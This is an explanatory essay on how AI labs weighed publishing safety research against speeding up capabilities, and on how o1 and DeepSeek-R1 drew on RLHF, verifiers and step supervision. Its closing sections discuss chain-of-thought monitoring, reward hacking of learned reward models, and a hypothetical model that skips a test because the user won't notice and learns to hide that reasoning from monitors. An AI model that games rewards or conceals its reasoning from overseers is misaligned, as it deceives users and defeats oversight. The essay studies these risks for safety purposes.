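OpenAI published its 800,000 step labels. By then, other organisations concerned with AI safety had decided to withhold some of their results. Publishing a discovery can speed up every laboratory, rather than only the one that made it.

The harm from publishing a discovery depends partly on who made it. Suppose laboratory A is on track to build a dangerous system in January 2030, and laboratory B in January 2031. B then finds a training method that saves six months. If B keeps the method secret, the first dangerous system still arrives in January 2030. If B publishes it, A can use it too and build its system by July 2029.

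If A makes the discovery instead, the first dangerous system arrives in July 2029 whether or not A publishes. But A leads B by eighteen months if it keeps the discovery secret and by twelve if it publishes, and it might use the longer lead to test its system more carefully.

A laboratory worried that its safety research will raise capabilities can avoid the research, do it without publishing it, or publish it but hold back the products. Keeping a method secret has a drawback if the method also makes systems safer, because other laboratories then build their systems without it. The policies that organisations announced between 2018 and 2023 mostly concerned publication and products.

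### MIRI and Conjecture keep results inside

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI was looking for concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely, and it couldn't predict what else those concepts might make possible.

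MIRI explained this with two comparisons. The first was to interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single approximate value. For a number between 4 and 9, it gives a square root between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. MIRI thought it should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if the theory turned out to be like this.

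Probability theory alone can't classify pictures of cats, but researchers relied on it when they developed machine learning. If a theory of alignment played a similar role, publishing it might start new lines of capabilities research. MIRI therefore favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

The danger was greater if AGI was far away, because if existing deep learning was about to produce it, capabilities researchers would have no time to build on MIRI's theory. MIRI's staff disagreed about how long AGI would take, and the update argued against a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

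Much of MIRI's case for secrecy was about productivity. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI also believed that outsiders gained little from its half-finished ideas, which took a long time to write up. It expected secrecy to speed up its research overall, even though hiring, raising money and getting comments from other scientists would be harder. MIRI would therefore have had reasons to work in private even if it hadn't been worried about capabilities.

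MIRI didn't ask anyone else to adopt the policy. It recommended the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as places to work, and praised Paul Christiano as a top-tier researcher who was tackling the core problems directly. Those teams had published their paper on learning from human preferences more than a year earlier. MIRI was cautious enough to hide its own theoretical work, but it raised no objection there to the research that became RLHF.

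Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) goes into much more detail. It covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, but not information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff marked each project as secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with certain groups, such as another alignment organisation. The policy's examples of hazardous information include code that trains networks faster and the news that Conjecture was interested in a technique someone else had already published, since this might draw attention to the technique.

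Conjecture used a simple calculation to explain why it kept secrets from its own employees. If each of n people keeps all the secrets with probability p, and they act independently, then:

chance that nothing leaks = pⁿ

A group of 30 people who are each 95% reliable has only a 21% chance of avoiding a leak, compared with 77% for a group of five. Even if all 30 are 99% reliable, the chance of a leak is 26%.

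Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, acted as coordinator and had access to every secret. Any employee could ask him to make a project secret, and he needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture could publish private work only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The outsiders it was considering included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed with each other about much of alignment research.

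These rules still allowed hazardous research. Conjecture expected some employees to come across ways of making AI more capable while they worked on alignment. For an experiment that might have capability benefits, one of the document's example scenarios suggests investigating it as a secret project. Conjecture could still gain from the result. One reader complained that the document explains how to handle a hazardous idea but gives little help in recognising one. The document does not mention human feedback or the grading of reasoning steps, but it defaults to secrecy for anything that could conceivably advance capabilities, which would seem to cover both.

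MIRI announced no end date for its policy, and Conjecture planned to review its rules every quarter. It is unclear whether either organisation still follows its policy in 2026.

### OpenAI shares its alignment methods

OpenAI took nearly the opposite position. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), written three months before ChatGPT's release, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu committed the company to sharing its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". They wanted every AGI developer to use the best available alignment methods.

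The commitment covered the disputed research, because human feedback and AI help for human judges were the first two parts of OpenAI's plan. Leike and his colleagues hoped that InstructGPT, which had needed about 20,000 hours of human feedback, would inspire other companies to invest more in aligning language models. Critch had expected this kind of progress to bring products out sooner. OpenAI wanted other companies to use its methods because the methods couldn't make those companies' systems safer otherwise.

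The words "when it's safe to do so" could have limited the policy a great deal, but OpenAI didn't say how it would judge whether sharing was unsafe, who would decide, or whether speeding up AI counted as a danger. The policy made no special provision for an alignment method that also raised capabilities, so OpenAI's release of the step labels nine months later was consistent with it.

The third part of the plan relied on capability gains. OpenAI wanted to build AI systems that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to let outside alignment researchers use them. It hoped that fairly narrow systems would be enough, but admitted that even the least capable systems able to help might be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

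In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and said the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But OpenAI also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise.

That ratio can rise even while the time left for safety research shrinks. Suppose a laboratory makes 2 units of safety progress and 10 units of capability progress a year, and dangerous systems arrive after 100 units of capability progress. The laboratory makes 20 units of safety progress in the ten years it has. If it instead makes 6 units of safety progress and 20 units of capability progress a year, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and total safety progress rises to 30 units, but it has only five years. By OpenAI's standard this is an improvement. In Nate Soares's model it could be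 a disaster, because some safety problems might take longer than five years however many people worked on them.

OpenAI also defended releasing products early. It argued that people and governments adapt better to a series of gradually improving systems than to one sudden change, and it cited InstructGPT and ChatGPT as progress towards more aligned models. It said it would change its plans if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not explain how it would recognise this. It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms. Habryka had argued a few weeks earlier that ChatGPT had already started such a race.

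OpenAI was once more reluctant to release models. It initially held back GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues later trained on human comparisons, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI later explained that it had then thought of AGI as a sudden event, so it treated existing systems with more caution than their apparent power justified. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this explanation in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* and worried that if OpenAI concluded only that it had looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake, it could misjudge a more dangerous system later.

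### Anthropic publishes RLHF but delays Claude

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) divides the company's work into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and alignment science. Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement-learning algorithms. Anthropic generally did not publish this research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities.

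Anthropic classed RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate as "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways of training models to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. It put the study of how well such methods work in a separate category, alignment science. A better source of reward would therefore count as alignment research, and a better algorithm for learning from a reward as capabilities research. The better source of reward could still improve a product as much as the better algorithm, and Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment methods were often economically valuable.

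Anthropic knew that people in AI safety argued about whether RLHF had "really" been safety research, and said that it had. It argued that its later work on Constitutional AI, debate and automated testing would have been impossible without RLHF, and that more honest models that accept correction can also help with alignment research. It added that if developers see that alignment makes models more valuable, they may invest more in making them safe. Critch had worried about this commercial benefit, but Anthropic counted it as an advantage for safety.

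Anthropic also warned that AI progress could become especially fast once AI systems helped with AI research, and wrote that this was already beginning. One of its two examples was Constitutional AI, which had made the company less dependent on human feedback. This warning is harder to reconcile with the decision to publish, because three months earlier Anthropic had given other laboratories a method that it now cited as an early example of the feedback loop.

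Anthropic, too, classed process supervision, which it called process-oriented learning, as safety research. It described the approach as perhaps the most promising way to train safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It did not consider whether training on good steps would also make models better at reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI reported a large gain in mathematics from grading steps.

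Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, and decided to use it for safety research instead. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Yet in April 2022, at about the time it withheld Claude, it published a long paper that disclosed much of the method for training this kind of assistant with RLHF.

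Publishing the paper while delaying the product makes sense if products speed up the field more than papers do. Habryka and Christiano's argument over ChatGPT suggests that they do, since both focused on the investment that followed its release. Anthropic's paper probably added little to what other companies could already learn, because OpenAI had described InstructGPT a month earlier. But delaying a product can slow a race only until another company releases a similar one. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's decision delayed the public's first experience of such an assistant by about eight months at most.

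The announced policies differ in what they restrict and in who applies them:

| Policy | What it restricts | Who decides | Treatment of human feedback and graded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Publishing most results | MIRI | Not mentioned |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Sharing information that could speed up AGI | Project members, the coordinator and, for publication, trusted outsiders | Not mentioned |
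| OpenAI, 2022 | Publishing alignment research that is unsafe to share | Not stated | Human feedback and critiques are part of the research to be shared |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Releasing products, if the harms come to outweigh the benefits | OpenAI | Uses InstructGPT and ChatGPT as examples of better alignment |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Publishing capabilities research and, in 2022, releasing Claude | Anthropic | Classes both as safety research |

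None of these organisations adopted Dan Hendrycks's rule that safety researchers should choose projects that affect general capabilities as little as possible. Only Conjecture proposed giving outsiders a say over what to publish, and only for work that a project's members already wanted to publish. OpenAI instead thought that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and Anthropic planned to let an outside organisation evaluate how capable and how safe its models were.

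### Did the safety-minded laboratories speed up the race?

Some critics thought these policies missed the main problem, which was that people worried about AI had founded and staffed the companies racing to build it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company concerned about climate change. He asked how such a company could feel no regret about its past drilling and plan no change in the present, yet promise to get everything right at some indefinite point in the future. He suspected that it might always be waiting for a final proof of crisis that never came. OpenAI was open to this criticism because it had not said what would make it change its plans.

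Critics argue that Anthropic's founders accelerated AI while at OpenAI by training GPT-3 and publishing "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters, and then started another company that had to keep up with the leaders. Anthropic itself says that several of its founders developed the scaling laws and that the same team led GPT-3's training. In a footnote, it adds that one motive was to move towards systems that could read and write, because people could more easily train such systems to engage with human values. This supports the suggestion that research on human feedback gave OpenAI a reason to build larger models.

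Dario Amodei did think about the danger of speeding up. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he argued inside OpenAI for scaling up its language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, so that the company would have time to make its models safe before less careful competitors caught up. This is the strategy of extending A's lead in the example of laboratories A and B.

The strategy works only if competitors do not speed up in response. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into large language models after GPT-3 appeared, while executives at Google and investors in China held back until ChatGPT succeeded. This is evidence against the common defence that someone else would have built such models just as soon. It also suggests that GPT-3 alone did not start the boom in spending. The criticism is mainly about building larger models, so it counts against research on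 human feedback only to the extent that this research was a reason for building them.

Anthropic replied that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. It argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, that methods such as Constitutional AI and debate work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how safety methods change as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will also require large models. Christiano's experience gives the argument some support, since most of the work he had planned as a follow-up to RLHF went badly on models as small as GPT-3. Hendrycks and Mazeika had rejected the same argument in 2022, partly because they expected other people to build the larger models anyway.

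Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its position, writing that it had to make every effort not to accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. People later disputed how far it had committed itself to this. Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left him believing Anthropic would build leading models for research but not release anything better than its competitors already offered. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, reportedly got the same impression from Amodei.

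In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best existing models. Some employees later said that the company had once had a general aim of staying behind the best models but had never explicitly committed to it. Their account is consistent with the 2023 document, in which Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities, though the document doesn't establish what Amodei told investors in private.

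By 2026 Anthropic no longer released its models with the caution that had delayed Claude. Its *Core views* and its statement about not publishing capabilities research were still on its website, along with an announcement that Claude Opus 5 was "a step change improvement" for its class of model. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic still follows the statement about publishing, because they can't see research it hasn't published.

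### What OpenAI publishes and withholds now

OpenAI has kept to the principle of sharing alignment research. It runs a blog for its alignment researchers, and the opening post, *Hello World*, offers sketches and unfinished ideas that OpenAI would not otherwise have published. It also funds outside research. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant and argued that no single organisation could ensure that AGI was safe.

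The principle has not led OpenAI to publish everything related to its alignment work. In 2024, it described in full its prover–verifier experiment, which studied how to make school mathematics easier to check. The following year, journalists connected that experiment with an internal "universal verifier". If their reports are right, OpenAI kept this related system to itself once it was useful for training commercial models. OpenAI has not explained this choice, which could reflect concern about speeding up AI, ordinary commercial secrecy or unfinished work.

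OpenAI also still defends gradual release. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers have to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory, taking small steps and measuring the results. A more recent essay on the company's website also promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and calls for broader measures. The promise covers building more capable models, not only releasing them. In 2023 the company had only suggested that the leading developers might one day agree to limit the growth of computing power.

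### DeepMind withholds research from its competitors

DeepMind's limits on publication seem to have had a commercial purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter review and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Nolan's summary of the report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI because it did not want competitors to benefit from them.

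DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field. Nolan mentioned no reversal when she described the rules in August 2026.

An embargo adopted to protect profits can still slow other companies down. If DeepMind finds a better way to train reasoning and keeps it secret for six months, its competitors get it six months later. Iris.ai's chief executive warned that the new rules would slow innovation in AI, which someone who shared Critch's worries might have considered a benefit.

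But a company protecting its products will withhold different research than one trying to reduce danger. MIRI and Conjecture wanted to withhold ideas that could make AI more capable, but both allowed for sharing them privately with other safety researchers. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Findings about faults in widely used systems are among the results outsiders most need to judge those systems' safety.

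For other secrets the motive is harder to identify. Publishing a more efficient training method would speed up Anthropic's competitors, so the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold it. Anthropic gave only the safety reason in 2023, and outsiders couldn't tell from its silence about such a method which reason was behind it. A laboratory could offer better evidence of its motives by publishing safety findings that embarrass it, or by showing hazardous results to independent safety researchers who don't compete with it.

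None of the accounts of DeepMind's rules explains how they apply to safety research. In 2022 DeepMind researchers had published a detailed comparison of process and outcome feedback, including a new best result on school mathematics. A similar paper about a leading reasoning model would be an obvious one to delay under rules that protect commercially valuable techniques.

DeepMind may also have lost some researchers because of the restrictions, a drawback MIRI had expected from its own secrecy policy. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Worldwide, in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired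 about two. Zeki's researchers thought the tighter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists.

Current and former employees also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The fall in hiring had several possible causes, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis went to Anthropic. Anthropic had announced its own limits on publishing capabilities research in 2023, so the freedom to publish is unlikely to have been their main reason for going there.

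## What reasoning models took from this research

OpenAI published its 800,000 step labels in 2023, but it said very little about how it trained its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its own reasoning model, R1, so readers can check which of the earlier methods it used and which it dropped. For o1, the evidence is limited to a few statements from OpenAI and a list of names.

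### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the first wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI trained it longer and let it write more before answering.

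*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how such training works. The researchers first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training a pretrained language model without giving it human solutions to imitate. In each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, giving its reasoning before its answer. A program then checked the answers by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics and by running the code on prepared tests in programming. Solutions also earned a reward for correctly marking where the reasoning began and ended.

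The algorithm then compared each solution with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and 4 reach the right answer, which is worth 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing about how to answer that question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million solutions.

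The training also penalised drift away from an earlier version of the model, as Ziegler and colleagues had done in 2019. But DeepSeek replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point. This would be risky in RLHF, where a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but a program that compares a number with an answer key is just as reliable when the reasoning before it is strange.

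According to the paper's revised version, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its solutions also grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began using "wait" more often when rechecking its work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought and was poor at tasks such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, a large amount of imitation training and a last stage that included learned models of helpfulness and safety. The results below compare both models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built from the same pretrained model:

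| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges the answers | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The table shows that rewarding correct answers produced most of the gain in mathematics, a general capability. The later stages, which used the more familiar methods, made the model commercially useful but added little to its mathematics score. People arguing about RLHF had often confused these two effects.

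### Reinforcement learning on language models

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a simplified version of PPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used for RLHF on InstructGPT. *DeepSeek-R1* cites their work for PPO's use on language models. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation.

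Safety researchers had made reinforcement learning a normal part of training language models. But PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's reasoning training removed the human judgement that RLHF was created to use. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down, a difficulty that doesn't arise for mathematics problems with known answers.

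DeepSeek could also draw on work from outside AI safety. It cites STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its own chains of thought, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Combining this idea with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm would have produced something close to R1-Zero. This weakens the case that reasoning training depended on safety research, although laboratories had gained years of practice running such algorithms on large language models through RLHF.

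In 2022, Uesato and colleagues, a safety-minded team at DeepMind, tried something similar to R1-Zero's training. They used reinforcement learning on final answers, and their model did no better on school math problems than one that imitated human solutions. This suggested that rewarding right answers was an inexpensive substitute for human solutions, but gave little reason to expect it to do much better.

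DeepSeek's account suggests why the result was so different two years later. Its first attempts, with two fairly small models, didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Larger models did improve, but size can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMind's model had 70 billion parameters and one of DeepSeek's successful ones had 32 billion. DeepSeek also pointed to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If that is right, the safety research could not have produced reasoning models in 2022 without further progress in pretraining.

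OpenAI has confirmed that it used reinforcement learning to train o1, but not which algorithm. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that reasoning could make models safer while also increasing "potential risks that stem from heightened intelligence".

### Trained verifiers

DeepSeek decided against rewarding R1's reasoning with a trained verifier like the one Cobbe, Kosaraju and their colleagues built in 2021. Its researchers had observed that learned reward models of every sort were open to reward hacking in long training runs, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation. This contradicts the idea that the part of R1's training that produced most of its mathematical ability was derived from trained verifiers.

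R1's last stage did use learned judges for questions without a checkable answer. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Anthropic had used this kind of AI feedback for harmlessness in 2022. DeepSeek trained a separate model to recognise unsafe answers from 106,000 labelled examples.

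DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. They appear to have helped a great deal. R1's score on Arena-Hard, another test in which a model judges the answers, rose from 75.6% to 92.3% during the stage. But V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so some of the gain may have come from training towards the test's criteria.

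There is direct evidence that OpenAI used a trained verifier with o1, but only to choose among finished solutions. It had o1 write 1,000 solutions to each AIME problem and ranked them with "a learned scoring function". The top-ranked solutions were right 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the most common answer among 64 solutions. Part of that difference may be due to the larger number of solutions.

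OpenAI used a similar method for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the system used a learned scoring function and two sets of test cases to choose 50 to submit. It earned 213 points, while random selection would have earned 156. OpenAI didn't report how much of the improvement came from the scoring function.

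Cobbe and Kosaraju had selected solutions in the same way in 2021, and both worked on o1. This is good evidence of a link between the earlier research and how o1 was used after training. OpenAI has not explained how it trained the scoring function, whether the function scored individual steps, or whether its scores also served as rewards during o1's training.

### Rewards for individual steps

DeepSeek tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, giving three reasons. Outside fields such as competition mathematics, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since models label steps unreliably and human labelling is too slow to scale up. Finally, a model trained with a learned reward model will learn to exploit it. DeepSeek published no scores from these attempts and warned that its failure didn't show the approach could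 never work.

This is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 result. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, the only use that *Let's Verify Step by Step* had measured. DeepSeek also tried them in reinforcement learning and concluded that the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

The two papers report results on the same test set. OpenAI's process reward model had reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem. R1-Zero reached 95.9% with a single attempt at each problem and no step labels. The two models differed in many other ways, including pretraining, so this isn't a fair test of the two kinds of supervision. But a company that had seen R1-Zero's result would have little reason to hire doctoral students to label steps in problems with known answers.

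Lightman had suggested in July 2023 that "a lot more data" might let outcome supervision catch up with process supervision, even though it doesn't show a reward model where each mistake is. He was discussing reward models, not the training of a model that writes solutions, but the same reasoning fits R1-Zero's millions of automatically checked solutions. OpenAI had paid for human labels, but a developer could use computing power to replace some of the information they provided.

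It remains plausible that OpenAI trained o1 with step-level rewards, since it had the labels and researchers who wanted to use them to train better models. But the fact that o1 works in steps is not evidence that OpenAI graded those steps. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, an OpenAI talk by three of the model's developers (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, 2024), described how o1 learned through reinforcement learning to divide problems into smaller parts and correct its errors. R1-Zero developed similar behavior with rewards only for its final answers and format.

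*o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, concludes that o1 explores possible solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search program, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it works. OpenAI's publications on o1 leave out how the company calculated the training reward, what questions and human labels it used, and whether its published step labels played any part. OpenAI also hides the raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so outsiders can't study them.

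### The people who worked on both

The clearest link between process supervision and o1 is the researchers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* has ten authors, and OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 includes five of them:

| Author of *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Role in OpenAI's list for o1 |
|---|---|
| Hunter Lightman | Foundational contributor |
| Vineet Kosaraju | Foundational contributor |
| Karl Cobbe | Foundational contributor |
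| Ilya Sutskever | Foundational contributor |
| Bowen Baker | Contributor, and internal tester for harmful behaviour |
| Yura Burda, Harri Edwards, Teddy Lee, Jan Leike, John Schulman | Not listed |

OpenAI named 21 people as foundational contributors, so four is a substantial share. Three of the 2023 paper's four primary authors are among the 21. OpenAI also credited people from related research for their work on o1. Nat McAleese, who led the work on CriticGPT, was a core contributor, and Yining Chen, one of the prover–verifier paper's two lead authors, was a contributor. Jonathan Uesato, who led DeepMind's comparison of process and outcome feedback, helped to evaluate o1 for dangerous capabilities.

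Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI when the process-supervision paper came out, is notably absent from o1's credits. He and Schulman had left for Anthropic before o1's release, but departure alone doesn't explain who is missing, because OpenAI credited Sutskever, who had also left OpenAI by then. Most of the paper's authors who went on to o1 came to it from work on mathematical reasoning. The credits are therefore better evidence that one reasoning project led to another than that OpenAI's alignment team supplied o1's method.

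Lightman's group, MathGen, also continued. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced Lightman as one of the researchers behind o1. Alex Wei said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that he was on MathGen too. Wei was a core contributor to o1, and in 2025 he and two colleagues trained a model that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

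Other researchers brought ideas from elsewhere. Sequoia Capital described o1 as a combination of language models and the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo, and Noam Brown was already known for his work in reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the 21 foundational contributors had not co-written the process-supervision paper. The overlap in names shows that knowledge could have passed from one project to the next, but no one can tell which knowledge mattered unless OpenAI describes the training.

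None of the ten authors worked on R1, but DeepSeek might have benefited from OpenAI's work indirectly, because some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether R1-Zero's method depended on such text, DeepSeek tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model another company had released in August 2024, the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training. This makes it unlikely that the method works only on models that have seen examples of o1's reasoning, though text from earlier models could still have helped.

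### What people had forecast

In early 2023, more than a year and a half before o1, an alignment researcher posted a list of twenty problems with RLHF. Under capability externalities, the researcher claimed that reinforcement learning already made pretrained models more capable, could make them much more capable still, and could go well beyond imitation. The researcher thought this had already shortened the time until dangerous AI and would continue to do so.

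R1-Zero supports the technical part of this forecast. It scored much higher on competition mathematics than the chat model made from the same pretrained model, without human solutions to copy. The forecast also named reinforcement learning as the method that would take models beyond imitation. But the entry is only a few lines long, in a post that explicitly left out the possible harm of RLHF research to the world, and it does not mention mathematics, checkable answers or long chains of thought. A reader in 2023 could have predicted stronger models from it, but not how developers would train them.

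The same list included a warning that reinforcement learning could make a model's thinking opaque. Ordinary language models were expected to do complicated reasoning in writing that people could read, but models trained with RLHF might not. The results so far are mixed. R1-Zero's training made its reasoning harder to read because the model switched between languages. But reasoning training also led models to write out far more of their work, and OpenAI presented o1's chain of thought as a new opportunity to see what a model was doing.

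Christiano's view that RLHF did not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk remains defensible, because R1-Zero improved using rewards from programs rather than people's preferences. But his view was a less useful guide to the effects of the wider research programme, since developers later applied the kind of algorithm used in RLHF to reasoning.

People trying to improve reasoning gave the more specific indications. Asked about synthetic data in 2023, Lightman said the important problem was using a large model to improve itself. Nobody had yet shown conclusively how to do this. R1-Zero later did it by learning from its own solutions, which were checked against an answer key. Lightman described this as a research goal, not a danger, so his remark belongs with the expectations that people welcomed.

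Two earlier arguments about safety also held up well in R1's case. Ought had expected strong pressure to train on outcomes, and Steven Byrnes had expected process supervision to become burdensome as systems grew more powerful. DeepSeek abandoned process supervision because it was burdensome and easy to exploit. These were not the difficulties Byrnes had described, however, and R1 was far from the kind of system he had in mind.

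### From grading the reasoning to leaving it alone

*Let's Verify Step by Step* recommended process supervision partly because it was easier for people to interpret. Sixteen months later, OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring o1's chain of thought, for example for signs that the model was manipulating its user. For this to work, OpenAI wrote, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought."

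Suppose, for example, that a model writing a program puts in its chain of thought that it will skip a test because the user won't notice. If a grader penalizes sentences like this, the model can avoid the penalty by doing the test properly or by leaving out the sentence, and training might reinforce either. In the second case, the program is as bad as before, and the people monitoring the model have lost their warning. Tamera Lanham raised this problem in 2022.

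Research from 2025 and 2026 repeats the warning that rewarding models for how their chain of thought looks can make it less informative, because they may learn to hide the reasoning a monitor is meant to catch. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during training, whereas process supervision grades the reasoning steps themselves.

The change is not quite a contradiction, because OpenAI's labellers in 2023 judged whether steps in a mathematical solution were correct, and a model that hides a wrong step there will usually still get the wrong answer. A grader looking for bad intentions has no final answer to check them against. But the 2023 paper presented its result as good news for alignment in general, and the argument from human endorsement was supposed to apply outside mathematics, where a model can hide a bad reason behind a good result.

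In its announcement of o1, OpenAI said it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but a few paragraphs earlier it reported that putting its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model human values. On a difficult set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for the first version of o1. Teaching a model to consider rules as it reasons is different from penalising it for forbidden thoughts, and OpenAI may have meant to exclude only the second. But both can affect what a model writes, and OpenAI didn't explain where it drew the line.

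DeepSeek made different choices for different rewards. Its helpfulness model judged only the final summary, so as to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its safety model read everything, including the chain of thought, and so did put pressure on what R1 wrote there. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

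A chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn a reward of 0.9 on an English question. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, similar to the "legibility tax" that Kirchner and colleagues measured in their prover–verifier experiment.

R1-Zero's mixing of languages also shows a limit to not grading the chain of thought. No grader judged the content of its reasoning, but training on final answers still changed how it wrote. A developer who doesn't grade the reasoning avoids one cause of misleading text, but then nothing in the reward keeps the text readable or honest. The developer also loses the benefit that Uesato and colleagues found in process feedback, which was that fewer of the model's right answers came from bad reasoning.

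### Verifiers return for proofs

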